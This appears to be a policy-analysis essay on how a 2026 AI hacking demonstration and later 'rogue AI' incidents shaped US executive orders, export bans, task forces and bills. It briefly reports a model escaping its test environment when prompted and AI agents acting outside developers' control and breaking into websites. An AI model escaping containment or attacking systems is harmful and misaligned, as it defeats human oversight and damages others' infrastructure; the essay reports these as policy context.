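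Bommasani and colleagues similarly thought society had to settle the rules for AI in a fraction of the time it took for seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968. That delay was tolerable partly because the 1959 design still worked nine years later.

Reporting rules suit a fast-moving technology better than rules based on a particular finding, because they don't require officials to predict correctly what models can do. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law's definitions can still become outdated. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change them, but the legislature must pass any change.

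## Whether one AI demonstration changed US policy in 2026

California, New York and Illinois based their laws largely on earlier bills and on each other's, so it is hard to attribute them to any single finding. The effect of a single demonstration is easier to judge in federal policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. President Trump had spent his first year back in office undoing his predecessor's AI safety policies, but eight weeks after the announcement he signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them.

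### What Anthropic reported and who could check it

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said about a week later that it would not release it to the public, as Forrest recounts in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026). In the company's own tests, the model had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and browsers. When testers asked it to try to escape a closed test environment, it escaped and then emailed one of its developers to report the escape. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including banks, software makers and communications companies.

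All of this came from the company that built the model and had reasons to publicise it. Vice President JD Vance suggested in 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future rivals. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

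Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" because it would not agree to "all lawful use" of its models. The company stood to gain if officials decided it was indispensable. By September it was about to go public (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*).

But officials did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's claims. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was soon using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities. This was good evidence that such models could find flaws, but weaker evidence of how much damage attackers would do with them, because defenders could use the same models to find and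 repair the flaws first.

### From the repeal to a signed order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to test their models for safety and share the results with the government. Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

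After the Mythos announcement, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. It cited security, but Platformer reports that it also worried Anthropic would lack the computing power to serve the government, which Anthropic denied. At the time, one group of officials was working to phase out Anthropic's models over six months, while another was trying to get Mythos to more agencies.

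In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models. The centre published a page announcing the agreements, but within days its staff were told to take it down without explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI.

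Trump then withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China, as Just Security reports. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

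The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If it counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

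### The ban, the secret framework and the task force

On 9 June Anthropic released two related models, Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, to its general customers. On 12 June, when the voluntary arrangement was ten days old, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to order the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

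According to Anthropic, the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the risk was no different from that of models already on sale. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that it got both models back on 1 July. In the meantime, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, OpenAI had confirmed that under government pressure it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations.

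Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government finished the details of the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. In October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

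In September, six companies signed a separate, nonbinding accord with the White House, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

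### How much the finding explains

The timing is consistent with the demonstration having been decisive. The administration had moved away from testing models before release for almost fifteen months, then reversed direction in eight weeks. By comparison, the discovery of the ozone hole took about two years to change how negotiators saw the problem, if Litfin is right.

The order's content fits the Mythos demonstration too. Mythos showed that a model could find large numbers of software flaws, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The test for which models are covered measures only hacking ability.

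Some evidence suggests that officials' views of the problem changed. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, had complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to win favourable regulation. In May he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that "we need to take steps now to harden our systems". He seems to have accepted what the demonstration showed, but he still opposed the safety reviews of American models that others thought it justified.

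The evidence that Mythos caused the order comes mostly from journalists and unnamed sources. The order doesn't mention Mythos, and before Trump signed it, the White House dismissed talk of such orders as speculation. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, but its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Given the timing, it is hard to believe that the Mythos finding played no part, though anyone who relied on citations would conclude that it hadn't.

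A comparison with earlier warnings also supports the case that Mythos changed policy. OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings about biological threats in the spring of 2025, but the administration did not restore the testing requirements in response. A few weeks later it renamed the testing institute, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". A company's warning was therefore not enough by itself. Mythos differed in that officials could watch it find flaws in software they used.

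Bargaining and worries about China seem to have settled the order's terms: whether the government would get 14, 30 or 90 days to examine a model, and whether cooperation would be voluntary. The finding does not explain those terms, because knowing that a model can find flaws doesn't settle either question.

It also explains the ban of 12 June poorly. The trigger was a reported way around the safeguards on a different model. According to Just Security, the *Wall Street Journal* traced the government's letter to concerns that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by Transformer, suggests that officials were not very frightened and were mainly pursuing their feud with Anthropic. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later counts against this, since OpenAI was not part of that feud. But fear and the feud could both have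 motivated officials, and the government has published nothing that would show how much each mattered.

### Ideas that were already in the files

Someone who favours knowledge creep can point out that little of the policy was new. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that many of the ideas under discussion in May were already in Biden's order. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) calls the framework "more or less" the plan that Biden's officials worked out in 2023. The institute that signed the May agreements had also survived the change of government, under a new name.

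The two orders are similar, but less so than Techdirt claims. Biden's order required developers to submit the results of their own tests. Trump's order gives the government access to the model itself to run a classified test, but developers can refuse. The newer policy is therefore more intrusive for companies that take part and weaker for those that refuse.

One of Axios's sources said that a testing framework was being developed before Anthropic released Mythos. That framework would have had the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use, whereas the June order is about examining models before their developers release them. The framework's earlier start is therefore not strong evidence against the view that one finding was decisive. The source's account suggests that the White House's cyber office was already worried about insecure AI in government, but it doesn't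 show that anyone there was planning to review new models before release.

Creep explains the direction of events less well. The new administration revoked the order, renamed the institute and publicly mocked the idea of testing, rather than drifting towards it. In May 2025 it also rescinded a rule that would have created an export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review gives this as one reason export-control law was a strained fit for the ban a year later.

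Perhaps the career staff had absorbed the idea while their political superiors had not. That would explain how an administration with no plan of its own could produce a detailed order in eight weeks. Internal memos from 2025 could confirm this, but nobody outside the government has seen any. Even if Protect Democracy's lawsuit had succeeded, it would have produced few of them, because the group had narrowed its request to the finished framework and a few related records.

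Kingdon's theory of windows of opportunity fits these facts better than creep does. Specialists had prepared a proposal years earlier, and it stayed available after politicians rejected it. Mythos then supplied a problem the politicians recognised. On this account, the research of 2023 mattered a good deal, although it had not changed the minds of the people who eventually used it.

### Who gained control

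There was a contest between departments, as Daviter's theory of knowledge shifts would lead us to expect. Economic and technology advisers worried that new rules would delay the release of AI products, while security officials worried about a major cyberattack. Axios described a tug-of-war over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test advanced models. The removal of the web page about the May agreements looks like part of that contest, though nobody has explained the removal.

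The security side gained a lot from the June order. A month earlier, the Commerce Department's centre was preparing to test models from three companies, but under the order the director of the NSA decides which models matter, and the agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary. As Daviter would predict, the new authority measures the problem in its own way, with a secret test of hacking ability. One assessment in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a "fairly major win" for the administration's safety contingent and a significant loss for the wing around Sacks.

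The transfer of power was only partial, however. The order puts the Treasury, an economic department, in charge of the framework jointly with the NSA and the agency that defends civilian networks. It mentions the National Cyber Director, whose office had hosted the talks with companies in May, mainly as someone to consult. BGR found that the Commerce Department had gained a little, because the rejected draft had left its secretary out of the consultations.

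The ban of 12 June is even harder to reconcile with a shift, because the Commerce Department issued it. If the security agencies had taken over the issue, we would expect the ban to come from them. Commerce did use its export-control powers, which exist for security reasons, so the security view of AI may plausibly have prevailed even inside an economic department. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, since a ban from either side would then count as evidence for a shift. The October task force is clearer evidence of one. Its chair runs the intelligence agencies, although one of his deputies heads the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, and Stan's report on the December meeting.

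A shift alone also can't explain the timing. The security agencies and the Commerce Department were both already interested in AI in 2025, when testing was out of favour. Daviter expects rivals to use research that may have been available for years, but this contest began within weeks of a new demonstration. This looks most like the mixed case in which a single finding starts a fight over who should be in charge.

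Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* questions whether US policy changed much. It argues that the order continued Trump's usual way of governing, which relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rules. Later events support this, since the government banned one company's models and pressed another to limit a release without publishing a standard for either decision. But the continuity is mainly in method, because the administration used its discretion to leave new models alone in 2025 and to restrict them in 2026.

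Overall, Mythos probably determined when the policy changed and why it was about hacking. It determined much less about what the government did.

### Hacking and loss of control

The administration's new concern covered only some of the risks researchers had warned about. On 10 June Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The previous week's order had dealt only with cyberattacks.

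The Mythos announcement also contained some evidence about loss of control, since the model had escaped its test environment, but this evidence was weak because the testers had asked it to try. Officials based a policy on the flaws in browsers and operating systems but none on the escape. The government already had agencies that protected networks and knew what to do with a list of software flaws, but no agency was responsible for keeping AI systems under human control. Daviter's point that departments look for what fits their existing work explains this well.

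*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of a think tank, argues that a lack of political will is the main problem in AI safety. The author writes that developers and governments don't apply good practices they already know of because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The author therefore argues for putting more effort into talking to officials and relatively less into research, but acknowledges that the think tank itself talks to officials and says readers should discount the argument accordingly.

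The author's team counted how often certain words appeared in 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI:

| Word or subject | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The contrast is large, but the count exaggerates it. A search for "cyber" also counts mentions of cyberbullying and the names of government agencies, while someone worried about loss of control could easily write a long submission without the word "takeover". The submissions are also indirect evidence of what officials think, because they came from organisations that wanted to influence policy. The post has more direct evidence on Congress. Forty current members, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans. The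 author thought about three of them were ready to make some personal sacrifice to push for safety.

Much of the advice resembles an attempt to bring about enlightenment on purpose. The author thinks officials rarely change their minds after one meeting and need to hear the same message from several independent people, so funders should stop treating repetition as waste. Weiss described a similar process, but as one that happens without much planning, and there is little evidence on how far advocates can speed it up. The post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

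The Mythos case supports half of the argument. Proposals for testing had existed since 2023, so a shortage of policy research can't explain why, in early 2026, no federal rule required developers to test their models. The government lacked the will. But advocates had failed for more than a year to create that will in this administration, and the will to review new models appeared within weeks of a technical demonstration. If the same is true of loss of control, a convincing experiment might persuade more officials than another hundred meetings, and designing one is research. The author comes close to conceding this by listing, among the causes of low awareness, the lack of any event so far that the public could recognise as pointing to catastrophe.

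### The alarm of September 2026

Two months later, in the second week of September, loss of control became front-page news when current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that their industry was risking human extinction. The best-known was Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. More prominent people had said similar things for years with less effect. Kahn attributes the difference to news of "rogue AI" incidents, in which AI agents had acted outside their developers' control, and to people's own experience of using agents. The audience had therefore become readier to believe a mostly old warning, as we would expect from the enlightenment model.

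Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei came out in favour of a coordinated slowdown, but Congress did not follow. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes Senate talks that OpenAI supported but that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX".

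Even legislators who wanted to act tended to describe the danger as a form of hacking. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to assess advanced AI systems, citing swarms of rogue agents that had broken into public websites. They wrote that the incidents had removed doubts about the agents' ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". An agent that escapes its developers' control and attacks a website raises concerns about both loss of control and hacking, and the senators emphasised hacking, which Washington had already accepted as a concern.

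The two episodes differed in more than the presence of a demonstration, so they are weak evidence that demonstrations change policy when warnings don't. In the spring the president could act alone, and he chose a voluntary scheme that cost companies little. In September those raising the alarm wanted laws or a slowdown. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, an election was weeks away, and a slowdown conflicted with the administration's aim of staying ahead of China. Congress hadn't passed a law in response to Mythos either. It would be fairer to compare the September warnings with a demonstration that called for an equally expensive response.

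September's alarm also had some effect. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force less than three weeks after his post about the hoax. At its first meeting, in October, the force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The president may not have changed his mind, but loss of control had reached the government's agenda. Incidents and resignations seem to have done more to put it there than any one study.

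By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI but had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, which would give back to Commerce much of what the security agencies had gained. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties and the first to deal directly with AI systems that improve themselves. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, whereas OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview within a few weeks.
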